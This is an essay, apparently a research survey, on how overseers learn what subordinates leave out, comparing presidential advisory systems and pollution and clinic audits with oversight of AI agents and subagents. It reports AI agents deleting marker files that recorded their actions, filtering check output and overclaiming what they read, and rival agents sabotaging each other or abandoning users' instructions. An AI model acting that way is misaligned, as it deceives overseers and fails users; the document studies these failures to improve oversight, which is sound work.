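The overseer needs more than the result when the claim is about how the agent did the work, or that something is absent. Results can also mislead when the agent can alter them. In the experiment with the planted module, running the code created a marker file, but some agents later deleted or overwrote it. Only a separate log of file changes showed what had happened.

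A report can cite accurate evidence that doesn't support its claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that ran a program to look for errors in its code, then filtered the output down to a line with the number of files checked (236) and the time taken (144 milliseconds). That line shows the check ran, but not what it found. The overseer needs the full output, which is still much shorter than the agent's trace.

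The extra context an overseer needs can be quite small. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes a test of whether agents had read all the files they claimed to. An AI judge could check this without the files themselves, by comparing the agent's final report with an automatic record of which files had appeared in the agent's context. If the agent claimed to have read a file in full but the file wasn't in the record, the judge counted an overclaim unless the report disclosed the gap.

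A similar record of pages would show the purchasing manager that the contract jumps from page 11 to page 13. She could not learn from it, or from the subagent's full trace, whether page 12 contains a penalty, because the subagent never had that page. She would have to ask the supplier for it.

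## Which controls helped presidents and agencies learn what subordinates left out?

Asking the supplier about page 12 works because the supplier has the whole contract and didn't write the report. Presidents and agency heads have similarly found a second source, made subordinates argue in front of them, or sent someone to check. Historians have described the arrangements around presidents in detail, but they can't test how the same presidency would have gone without them. The better evidence comes from pollution boards and rural clinics, where researchers could measure what happened when the checking changed.

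### Rivals and private sources under Roosevelt

Franklin Roosevelt gathered information by making people compete to supply it. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who worked in Truman's White House, recorded one aide's account in *Presidential Power* (1960). Roosevelt would ask the aide to get the story on some complicated business. When the aide came back days later with a discovery, the president would already know it, along with something the aide had missed. Roosevelt usually didn't mention where he had heard it. The aide said that after this had happened once or twice, "you got damn careful about your information."

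The method can work even if the president knows little, as long as the aide can't tell which facts he knows. Suppose Roosevelt has already heard one in five of the awkward facts about a programme, and an aide leaves out four of those facts. There is a 59% chance that Roosevelt knows at least one of the four.

Arthur Schlesinger Jr.'s *The Coming of the New Deal* (1958) describes how Roosevelt checked official reports against private channels. These included friends outside the government, letters from the public and his wife Eleanor, who travelled widely and told him what she saw. Gailmard and Patty modelled bypasses of this kind. Roosevelt also gave officials overlapping jobs. Harold Ickes and Harry Hopkins both ran public works programmes, so each had a reason to tell the president what the other had left out. Their disputes had to go to Roosevelt because nobody below him could settle them.

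This took a lot of his time, and his officials were busy defending their jurisdictions. Ickes repeatedly threatened to resign. Schlesinger admitted that the overlaps were sloppy and caused trouble, but thought the looseness also attracted bold people to government. The New York Review of Books' *Franklin Delano Roosevelt* credits him with using more talented advisers, and using them more extensively, than any other modern president. The system may not have worked without such talented people.

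No later president has fully copied Roosevelt's methods. His aides were mostly generalists, but Brookings (2016) traces how the White House began to divide staff by function under Truman. Specialists are less able than generalists to check each other's accounts. An aide who specialises in congressional relations, for example, can do little to check one who specialises in labour disputes. The evidence that Roosevelt's methods worked comes largely from people who admired him, and nobody counted how often a rival supplied a fact that he would otherwise have missed.

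### Making advisers argue in front of the president

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, wanted the benefits of disagreement without that much disorder. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he proposed "multiple advocacy", in which advisers with different views debate important decisions in front of the president and a neutral manager keeps the debate fair.

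George set three conditions: the advocates need roughly comparable resources, the president has to take part, and there must be time for a proper argument. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972) counts as resources not only staff and expertise but also access to the president, allies in Congress and responsibility for carrying out the policy, since an official who will have to implement a decision gets more of a say in it. Giving the defense secretary and his opponent twenty minutes each doesn't make the debate equal if he brings a hundred analysts' work and she brings a memo she wrote over the weekend.

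George drew on past decisions about intervention and escalation to identify nine ways advice goes wrong. In one, advisers settle their differences among themselves and give the president a unanimous recommendation, much as the agencies did with the count of enemy forces in Vietnam. In another, only a plan's supporters have tested its key assumptions. The president may also depend on a single channel of information, or nobody may be willing to argue for an unpopular option.

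The manager's job is to notice these problems before the president decides. He can strengthen a weak advocate, bring in someone to argue for a neglected option, open another channel or arrange an independent check of a plan's assumptions. George assigned this job to the president's national security adviser, provided the adviser did not also recommend policies, defend them in public, protect the president's political interests or carry out decisions. Poindexter's staff broke the last of these rules when they ran the Iran operation, which left them responsible for arranging a review of their own work.

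I. M. Destler, a foreign policy scholar at Brookings, doubted in a reply in the same journal, *Comment* (1972), that a neutral manager would have enough leverage. A national security adviser can make the secretary of defense share his figures largely because the secretary thinks the president listens to the adviser. An adviser who gives up advising the president may lose the influence needed to keep the debate fair.

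George defended his proposal in a *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler* (1972). His original design already partly addressed Destler's criticism, since it required the president to take part and allowed him to lend the manager authority. But the system then depends on the president wanting to hear the argument, which Nixon did not.

Later work suggests that George drew the manager's role too narrowly. *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, a thesis on how the design worked in practice, concludes that public speaking and diplomacy do not necessarily make a manager ineffective, but that the system fails when he stops caring whether information flows freely and all the advisers can take part. Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, likewise thinks a neutral broker can give the president his own advice if he represents everyone else's faithfully. If colleagues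 stop trusting him to do that, they will go to the president privately.

Thirty years after his first article, George reviewed the research with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They found that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped improve decisions and uncover avoidable errors, but that presidents had applied the design unevenly, which made it hard to evaluate. George was partly judging his own proposal, so the second finding is perhaps more telling. He had recognized from the start that a crisis leaves little time for debate just when a president most needs it.

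### Eisenhower in 1954 and Johnson in 1965

Two American decisions about Vietnam come closest to a test of these controls. In 1954 Eisenhower decided not to intervene when Communist-led forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. In 1965 Johnson sent American troops into a large-scale war when the South Vietnamese government was close to collapse. Burke and Greenstein, in *How Presidents Test Reality*, used declassified records and interviews to compare how each president handled advice.

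Eisenhower wanted the responsible officials, with their different viewpoints, in front of him so that he could "listen to them debate". His National Security Council met regularly, and its staff papers set out disagreements between departments. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, favoured an air strike to help the French. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, opposed intervention and had his officers work out how many troops a ground war would take. Eisenhower could therefore weigh the case for a strike against an estimate of the ground war that might follow.

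Johnson preferred small, informal meetings, including his Tuesday lunches. His CIA director, John McCone, wrote in a memorandum that Johnson "wanted no more divisions of opinion". When Vice President Hubert Humphrey sent him a memo against escalation in February 1965, Johnson shut him out of discussions of the war for months. Burke and Greenstein conclude that Johnson's approach discouraged open exchange, although it did not end all disagreement.

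The comparison is persuasive about the quality of the debate but less so about its effect on the decision, because the circumstances differed. In 1954 France was fighting the war, whereas by 1965 the United States had made its own commitments, some of them under Eisenhower. Johnson's daily diary is also an unreliable basis for counting whom he consulted, since it became more systematic during his presidency and often missed informal evening conversations.

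Johnson also knew more than his closed meetings might suggest. In a recorded telephone call in May 1964, he told his national security adviser that he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for and didn't think the United States could get out. Logevall argues in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* that outside pressures did not force Johnson to escalate. If so, he had room to act on his doubts, and another frank memo might not have changed his mind.

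### Connecting the agencies

Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, looked for the same pattern in many more countries. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), he asked whether leaders misjudge international crises less often when their diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers can reach them and check one another's claims. He calls these systems integrated. In a siloed system, each agency reports to the leader but can't see what the others report. In a fragmented system, the leader mostly shuts the agencies out.

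Jost's data cover 152 countries from 1946 to 2015, according to Mastro's (2025) review of the book, *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*. States with integrated institutions achieved their goals in crises more often than other states. Institutional design was also a better predictor of crisis outcomes than whether a country was a democracy.

China under Mao Zedong shows the effect the connections can have, because the leader stayed the same while the institutions changed. In 1962 Mao learned that Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan, was planning to attack the mainland. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost describes candid meetings at which foreign ministry officials suggested that the United States was probably not behind the plan. They checked through a diplomatic channel in Warsaw and received confirmation in an answer that President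 Kennedy had personally approved. The cable went to Mao, the military, the intelligence agency and other senior leaders, so no single official could decide what Mao heard about it. China prepared its defences and didn't attack.

By 1969 Mao had broken most of these links in the Cultural Revolution. He ordered an ambush of Soviet troops on the border, expecting Moscow to back down, but the Soviet Union escalated. Jost, in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China’s International Crises*, says that officials in such a system stop trying to find out what is true and try to work out what the boss thinks. If they can't, they write reports too bland to get them into trouble. Jost finds that institutions help explain most of China's miscalculations between 1949 and 2012.

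Leaders give up good information because the officials who supply it can use it against them. For example, a foreign ministry can use what it knows to embarrass a president in public, and an army can use what it knows to remove him. This risk also makes Jost's results harder to interpret, because if leaders connect their agencies when they already trust them, that trust might improve decisions in other ways.

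Mastro objects that Jost sometimes treats the agencies' information as clearer than it was. Officials can be wrong or can disagree about what the evidence means, and a leader may dismiss accurate advice because it doesn't fit his beliefs. Better connections would not have kept Johnson from dismissing accurate advice for that reason.

### A signature after Iran–Contra

The Tower Commission recommended against new laws on how the National Security Council should work. In 1987 Reagan accepted its advice and barred the council's staff from running covert operations. Brent Scowcroft, one of the commission's three members, became George H. W. Bush's national security adviser in 1989. He set up two committees, one of department heads and one of their deputies, that met without the president to review issues before they reached him. Later presidents kept both committees.

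Congress went further in 1991, when it passed a law requiring the president to approve every covert action in a written finding, whichever part of the government carries it out. In an emergency, the president can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours, but a finding can't authorize something that has already happened. The president must normally also tell the congressional intelligence committees. A separate law gave the CIA an inspector general whom the Senate has to confirm.

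The written finding is a clever control because it doesn't rely on the president asking the right question. Poindexter could keep quiet about the diversion without leaving any form that Reagan expected to see incomplete. Under the 1991 rules, an official who doesn't bring a covert operation to the president has no legal authority to run it.

A signature still doesn't prove that the president understood the decision. Reagan signed a finding on the arms sales in January 1986 after Poindexter briefed him aloud from the covering memo, which Reagan apparently did not read. The lack of another scandal quite like Iran–Contra doesn't show that the reforms worked either, since such scandals were rare before them. The reforms also add lawyers, paperwork and delay to operations that may be urgent, and they make leaks more likely because more people have to know about each secret.

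### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A president who hears no dissent can order someone to provide it. The psychologist Irving Janis, who studied how close-knit groups make disastrous decisions, suggested appointing one adviser as devil's advocate to criticize whatever the others agree on.

Johnson's White House had something similar in George Ball, the under secretary of state, who opposed escalation in Vietnam. Ball meant what he said, but his colleagues came to treat him as the house devil's advocate. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the White House, called this "domestication". It let Ball feel he had done his duty and the others feel they had listened, while the policy continued unchanged.

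Experiments support the distinction between sincere and assigned dissent. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to dissent. Sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas than any of three versions of the assigned role, including when the person playing it really held the view. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey, 2002), groups of employees and managers chose what to read before making a business decision. Groups whose members agreed at the start mostly picked articles that supported their view. A devil's advocate reduced this bias somewhat, and real disagreement within the group reduced it more.

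A sincere dissenter keeps arguing after the meeting and may have spent weeks looking for evidence, while an appointed critic can stop once he has made his speech. But the laboratory tasks were short, and the participants had no careers to risk. A government may also have no one with the relevant knowledge who sincerely opposes a plan. George and Stern still thought an appointed critic helped somewhat against conformity, though the role was hard to use well.

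### Who pays the auditor?

Outside the White House, superiors have tried to get information from people whom their subordinates don't control, but creating the channel is not always enough. *Institutional Ambiguity Enables Successful Centralization* (Trinh and Lu, 2025) compares reforms in China and Vietnam that let low-level officials report directly to the central government. Distortion fell in China, where it was unclear how much power local leaders still had over those officials, but continued in Vietnam, where local leaders plainly kept their authority. Officials who can report directly to the capital won't do so freely if the person they might complain about is still their boss.

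The Indian state of Gujarat had the same problem with pollution audits. Its regulator required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. The regulator randomly chose half the factories, assigned their auditors at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept the old system.

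The engineers also took measurements at factories under the old system, so the researchers could see how accurate the usual reports were. Auditors there reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but the real share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction.

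Because the researchers assigned factories at random, the results are strong evidence that the reforms caused both changes. But they tested the reforms together, so it is hard to separate the effect of the random checks from the effect of changing who paid. The reforms also required the regulator to set a realistic fee, run the central fund and pay for some measurements twice.

### Automatic monitors and red flags

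China went further and stopped relying on local officials to report air pollution. Cities had reported their own pollution levels to the central government, which used the figures to judge city leaders. From 2012, the central government introduced automatic stations that sent readings directly to Beijing and the public.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu compared reported pollution just before and just after automation at 654 stations. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. Satellite data showed no matching jump in haze. If the new figures were right, the old ones had been about 26% too low. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the change, which suggests that the old reports had misled the public as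 well as the government.

The change came suddenly and on different dates in different cities, so the weather or the economy is unlikely to have caused it. The timing doesn't fully distinguish deliberate falsification from poor manual measurement, however. Automation also gave officials a reason to tamper with the sensors instead of the reports. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton gauze into monitoring equipment to make the air look cleaner, and a court convicted several of them in 2017. An overseer who relies on sensors has to pay to guard them against tampering.

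In Pakistan's Punjab province, inspectors visited rural clinics and filled in forms, which gave senior health officials a formal way to learn which clinics were short of staff. In *Data and Policy Decisions*, Michael Callen, Saad Gulzar and colleagues (2020) studied a smartphone app that sent the inspectors' findings to an online dashboard for those officials. Six months after the app was introduced, clinics received 104% more inspections than under the old system. After a year, they received 44% more, a difference that could be due to chance, and overall staff attendance had not clearly improved.

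The researchers also tested whether the way the dashboard displayed the findings mattered. It flagged a clinic in red if an inspector found three or more staff absent. That cut-off was arbitrary, so a clinic missing three staff was probably not much worse than one missing two, but only the first stood out on the official's screen. Doctors were present on 41.3% of later visits to flagged clinics, compared with 23.6% of visits to comparable clinics that weren't flagged.

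Here the official had the information but didn't pay attention to it. The unflagged findings were on the same dashboard, much as the doubts about Iraq's weapons were in the long estimate. A flag adds very little text, but someone has to decide in advance what triggers it. If clinic managers learn that three absences trigger a flag, they can make sure that only two people are ever missing. Even with a flag, doctors were absent more than half the time.

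### Inspect, or wait for complaints?

An overseer who can't inspect everything can wait for someone to complain. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984), calls this a "fire alarm" and routine inspection a "police patrol". In a police patrol, members of Congress examine a sample of an agency's work themselves. With a fire alarm, they give citizens and interest groups the right to see an agency's decisions, challenge them and ask Congress or the courts for help.

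McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols spend time on work that turns out to be fine, and a small sample misses most violations. If the White House staff holds back 2,000 papers a year, five of which matter, and the president has someone review 100 of them at random, the chance of finding even one of the five is only about 23%. People who have been harmed already know where to look, and they do much of the work of finding the violation.

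Oversight that relies on complaints fails when the people harmed don't know about the harm, or when the person they complain about controls how complaints are handled. A neighbour may smell smoke from a factory but can't measure the particles. In the Chinese prefecture that Pan and Chen studied, some citizens accused leaders who controlled the officials responsible for passing complaints on. Well-organized groups also complain more effectively than scattered ones, so a legislature that waits for complaints will hear more about a rule that annoys an industry than about one that slightly harms a million people.

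Benjamin Olken (2007) compared the two approaches directly in *Monitoring Corruption*, an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads. In some villages, the government raised the chance of an audit from about 4% to 100%. In others, the researchers encouraged residents to attend the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some of these villages also got anonymous comment forms. To measure missing spending, independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost. Guaranteed audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, while residents' participation had little effect on average. Audits may have worked better because villagers can't easily tell when materials are missing from a road.

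More inspections don't always help, though. In a second Gujarat experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and her colleagues doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The regulator's inspectors had been using complaints, past records and local knowledge to find the worst polluters, and most of the random visits went to other factories. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose for itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

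Random checks worked well on the auditors because any auditor might be lying and none could tell which readings the engineers would repeat. They worked poorly on factories because a few factories caused much of the harm and the regulator already had a good idea which ones. An overseer who has useful suspicions should act on them, but she also needs some random checks to find problems she doesn't suspect.

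### What the evidence supports, and at what cost

| Control | Best evidence | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlapping jobs and private sources | Aides' recollections, one president | The president's time, feuds between officials |
| Multiple advocacy | Case studies | Senior officials' time, hard to use in a crisis |
| Agencies that check one another | Comparison of 152 countries, case studies | Officials gain power over the leader |
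| Written approval of covert action | Rules that followed one scandal | Delay, paperwork, more people who know a secret |
| Sincere dissent | Laboratory experiments | Slower agreement |
| Independent auditors with random checks | Randomized experiment | Central fees, repeated measurements |
| Automatic measurement | Sudden change at 654 stations | Equipment, protection from tampering |
| Flags for senior officials | Comparison around an arbitrary cut-off | Inspections, the officials' attention |
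| Certain audits | Randomized experiment | An auditor at every site |
| Complaints | Theory, weak results in one experiment | Harm has to happen first, and victims have to notice it |

The causal evidence from the field all concerns things that someone had decided in advance to measure, such as dust, absent doctors or missing gravel. A contract auditor on the Gujarat model would catch a reader who falsely claimed to have seen every page if a page count was on her list. Presidents have most often lacked information that was on nobody's list. Rivals, dissenters and private sources can provide it, but the evidence that they do so reliably is much weaker.

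## Which of these controls work on AI agents?

Researchers can give AI agents the same job hundreds of times and change only who reads the files, whereas historians can't test what Johnson would have done in 1965 with different advisers. Researchers have tested close equivalents of several controls that presidents and agencies used, including going to the original source and asking rivals. Ford and Carter tried to work without a chief of staff and gave up, but some developers of AI agents have gotten good results by removing an intermediate layer.

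### Reading the source

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, ran the most direct test of source access. They asked agents 180 questions about invented facts, such as who designed a particular treaty, and gave them a folder containing the true record and misleading material that supported a wrong answer. A careful reader could notice signs that this material was misleading. They counted an error when an agent gave that wrong answer to a question it could otherwise get right.

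The researchers used two unmodified products. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 either searched the folder itself or relied on a subagent running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol either searched the folder itself or relied on a subagent running the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The table gives the number of errors in 180 questions. The two products faced different misleading material, so the columns don't show which product is safer.

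| Who read the files | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The orchestrator itself | 1 | 0 |
| A subagent on the same model as the orchestrator | 0 | 1 |
| A subagent on a weaker model | 75 | 44 |
| The weaker model, working alone | 136 | 58 |

A weaker subagent explains the harm better than delegation itself does. The errors disappeared when Opus 5 delegated to another copy of itself. Delegating to the weaker model was also harmless when the folder held nothing misleading. In a simpler system that Wang and Mannby built, Opus 4.6 made 4 errors when its subagent ran on the same model, 98 with GPT-4o mini and 148 with gpt-oss-20b.

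The researchers could read the subagents' reports in Claude Code, so they could find where the warning sign got lost. When Opus 5 read the files itself, it pointed out the problem with the misleading record in all 180 runs. Haiku's summary kept the warning sign in only 96 of 180 runs. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 runs where the summary dropped the warning sign (64%) and in 21 of the 96 where the summary kept it (22%).

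A better report would therefore have helped, but probably not as much as opening the file. Even this is uncertain, because Haiku may have dropped the sign in cases that were harder for other reasons. With a second kind of misleading material, Haiku kept the sign in only 55 of 180 summaries, and keeping it made no clear difference to the number of errors.

Wang and Mannby suggest that an orchestrator that delegates can still check claims but loses the occasion to do so. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it did the searching itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The misleading material also didn't fool agents in a code repository, where they could check a claim with a single search. But nobody has yet varied the checking while keeping the delegation fixed.

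Delegation itself did some harm. In a separate comparison, models accepted a false report in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a subagent's result, but in 18 of 39 when the same words arrived as a message from a fellow agent. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because the Claude Code system, with 75 errors, did far worse than Opus 5 alone but much better than Haiku alone. Either Opus 5 caught some of Haiku's mistakes, or Haiku did better at summarizing the files than at choosing an answer.

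Access to the source helps only if the source contains a clue and the reader can recognize it. When the warning signs were removed from one kind of misleading record, Opus 5 made 175 errors when it read the records itself and 173 when it relied on a subagent. Models also differ in which clues they detect. The kind of material that misled Opus 5 once in 180 questions misled GPT-5.6 Sol 99 times, even when Sol read the files itself. An orchestrator that opens the purchasing manager's contract can tell that a page is missing because the page numbers jump from 11 to 13. If the pages had no numbers, it might read the whole contract without detecting the gap.

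A separate simulation tested agents that combine other agents' conclusions without seeing the evidence. Five models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, received a report from a worker that another agent had tried to mislead. When the worker was misled, the models repeated its error in 751 of 757 trials. When the same models also received the original source, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were as mistaken as before.

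The orchestrator may not need to read everything. In a small test, errors fell from 15 in 40 trials to 3 when subagents had to quote the original record, and to 1 when a checker was told that the files might be unreliable. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance. Telling the orchestrator to read the record itself brought errors to zero. A checker that always expects trouble may also reject sound records, but we can't measure how often from trials that all contain something misleading.

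Weaker readers appeal to developers because they cost less. Anthropic's documentation lists cost control among the benefits of subagents. In *Forcing Opus to use subagents instead of reading files itself*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, one user describes forbidding Opus to read files in a 2,000-file codebase and having cheaper models read them instead. Token use fell about fourfold, and the user saw no loss of quality. The test was informal, and it used a codebase, the setting where Wang and Mannby found agents hardest to mislead.

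According to Leland's *Claude Code Subagents vs. Agents*, Claude Code's built-in agent for exploring files now runs by default on the same model as the main conversation, up to a limit. That makes it more like the equal reader in the experiment, although developers can still choose a cheaper model.

### Copies make poor rivals

Roosevelt's aides could catch one another out because they knew different people and noticed different things. Two subagents running on the same model are much less able to check each other because they are more alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents in this group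 could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Suppose that a contract reader overlooks a missing page 30% of the time. If a second reader's mistakes are independent, both will overlook it 9% of the time. But if the second reader overlooks 80% of the missing pages that the first one does, both will fail 24% of the time. Adding the second reader then doubles the reading but removes only a fifth of the failures. The orchestrator may also be more confident, because two reports agree.

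A model from another company may help less than one would hope. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement is a misleading measure because accurate models often agree by chance. On questions with two possible answers, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% and both wrong on about 1%, so they will agree on about 82% by chance. The paper's measure therefore subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement, then divides by the largest that difference could be. If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, the result is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. For questions with more options, the measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model favoured and how strongly.

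They applied this to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. A developer who replaces a weak pair of readers with a strong pair will get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be ones both readers make.

AI judges also favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models without an answer key, and each showed this bias even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. An orchestrator choosing between rival reports might similarly prefer the one with mistakes it would have made itself.

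Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. They couldn't make a model less similar to its judge while keeping it equally capable, and they measured similarity on multiple-choice questions. Their results don't show whether two current models would overlook the same missing page, but that is easy to test.

Copies can still be useful if they look in different places. Anthropic had 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum and choosing where to look, and they found 266. In another run, separate copies of the same model with fixed places to search found 21, including 9 that the group had missed. The totals aren't comparable, because the group used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. A developer could apply this to the contracts by asking one subagent to report each contract's terms on leaving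 early and another to look for anything missing or odd in the file, without showing either one the other's answer.

Whether contradictory reports help depends on the agent choosing between them. Anthropic gave a listening agent reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report, but the listener wasn't warned that any scout was unreliable. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the weaker Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Because the scouts were scripted, the test doesn't include the shared mistakes that make copies of the same model poor checks on each other.

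Counting votes among rival agents works badly when only one of them knows the decisive fact. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to make a decision such as whom to hire. The facts all four shared pointed to the wrong option, while each fact supporting the right one was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases and groups of other models in 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Human groups make the same mistake, either because nobody volunteers the unshared fact or because the person who knows it gives way once the others agree. An orchestrator that compares five reports should therefore investigate the one that disagrees instead of siding with the majority.

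Rival agents with the power to act can also sabotage each other. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another, and they began to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, sometimes by holding a contest after which the losers abandoned their users' instructions. That is better than sabotage, but it resembles a failure on George's list, in which advisers settle their differences before the president hears about them. A second contract reader can do its job without permission to change the files.

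### Saved work, full traces and reruns

The simplest form of inspection is to stop the orchestrator from rewriting what its subagents found. Anthropic recommends that subagents save finished work, such as code or a report, and send the orchestrator only a reference to it. For example, a subagent that reads contracts could save a table of exit clauses, and the orchestrator could pass the table to the manager unedited. This preserves whatever the subagent wrote down, but it won't reveal a missing page that the subagent never mentioned.

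That requires somebody to look at the trace or at a record made from it. When users of Anthropic's research system complained that it missed obvious information, the engineers at first couldn't tell whether the agents had searched badly, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools. Recording full traces let them find the causes and fix them. But they used the traces to investigate after users had raised the alarm, not to patrol for problems.

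Traces are less practical for an orchestrator that must decide right away. After two raw transcripts flooded his session, Garg wrote a standing rule that the orchestrator must not fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question. He also considered approving every set of subagents before it started, but dropped the idea because he expected to soon approve them all without thinking.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes a shorter record for each important decision. It lists the options, the choice, the reason for it, how confident the agent is, and what would change its mind. An agent reading a contract might record that it chose "the company can leave" over "unclear" because the notice clause on page 9 mentions no penalty, and that a penalty clause anywhere else would reverse the choice. An overseer who reads this would know to ask whether the agent saw every other page.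 A related rule that the paper describes also requires an agent to state in its final report what it did not verify.

Lumbroso worries that agents will write explanations to win approval. He cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A record of reasons could have the same effect, since an agent that learns what its overseer likes can fill in all five parts convincingly. He therefore wants someone to test the records in two steps.

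In the first step, a second reader sees only the record and predicts whether a particular change, such as adding a penalty clause on page 14, would alter the choice. Then the agent's model redoes the job twice without seeing the record, once with the original material and once with the added clause. If the reader predicted that the clause would reverse the choice but the choice stays the same, the stated reason may not have influenced it. An irrelevant change, such as a new letterhead, serves as a control. If that alters the choice, either the record left out something that influenced it or the model's answers vary by chance.

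The test checks whether the record predicts what the model does, not whether its claims about the contract are true. Lumbroso has only proposed the test and has not run it on any case, although he says more than 1,000 suitable documents exist from about 70 projects. In a small audit of his own practice, all ten records he examined gave the consequences of being wrong where they should have said what would change the decision.

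He does give one public example of a stated reason exposing a mistake. For a free disk-cleaning tool he maintains, a draft record included a recommendation to switch off one of the tool's default settings. A collaborator checked the stated reason against the code and found that the setting had been off since 2022. Without that reason, the collaborator would have had less to check, but a careful reviewer might have caught the mistake anyway.

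When Wang and Mannby repeated the same test on the same fact, the two results disagreed 13% of the time. A single pair of runs therefore can't show whether the changed clause or chance caused a different answer. A developer needs many runs of each version, so reruns are practical for learning about a model's habits but not for checking each report.

### One agent instead of six

A company can also avoid some hand-offs. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises companies to fold many of their subagents back into the main agent. Anthropic's staff had often seen each team in a company build its own subagent, so that the system mirrored the organization chart. They found that a single agent with "skills", sets of instructions it loads only when needed, frequently gave better results than a team of subagents or one enormous set of instructions, and was often cheaper and faster.

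Anthropic had already given similar advice, so this was less of a reversal than it might seem. In January, *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) said single agents handle most business workflows well, and in April, *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommended starting with the simplest design that could work. Anthropic still recommends subagents when a single agent's performance measurably declines as its context fills up, when tasks can run in parallel and their contexts won't be needed afterwards, or when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

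Shopping is a good example of a job to give to a single agent. 智东西's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's design for shopping agents, explains that the customer's budget, preferences, basket and orders all come up in one conversation. With separate agents for searching and customer service, each hand-off would take time and tokens and lose some of that context. The report also mentions that shopping baskets grew by up to 35% at retailers that used the agent, but that figure isn't a comparison between one agent and several.

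The evidence for folding is limited in general. It comes from Anthropic's work with customers, whom the company doesn't name, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*. After folding, one customer measured roughly twice the speed of its earlier design. Yuan and colleagues' finding that extra layers lowered scores also supports folding, as does Stojanovska and colleagues' comparison on web searches, but Kim and colleagues found a large gain from subagents on financial analysis.

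Folding also removes an independent reviewer. Yan found that a reviewer caught more problems when it had not seen the coding agent's context. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, argues instead that the main agent can review its own work if it has tokens to spare, so dozens of specialist subagents are unnecessary. A reasonable compromise is to let one agent do the reading and have a fresh one, on an equally strong model, check it.

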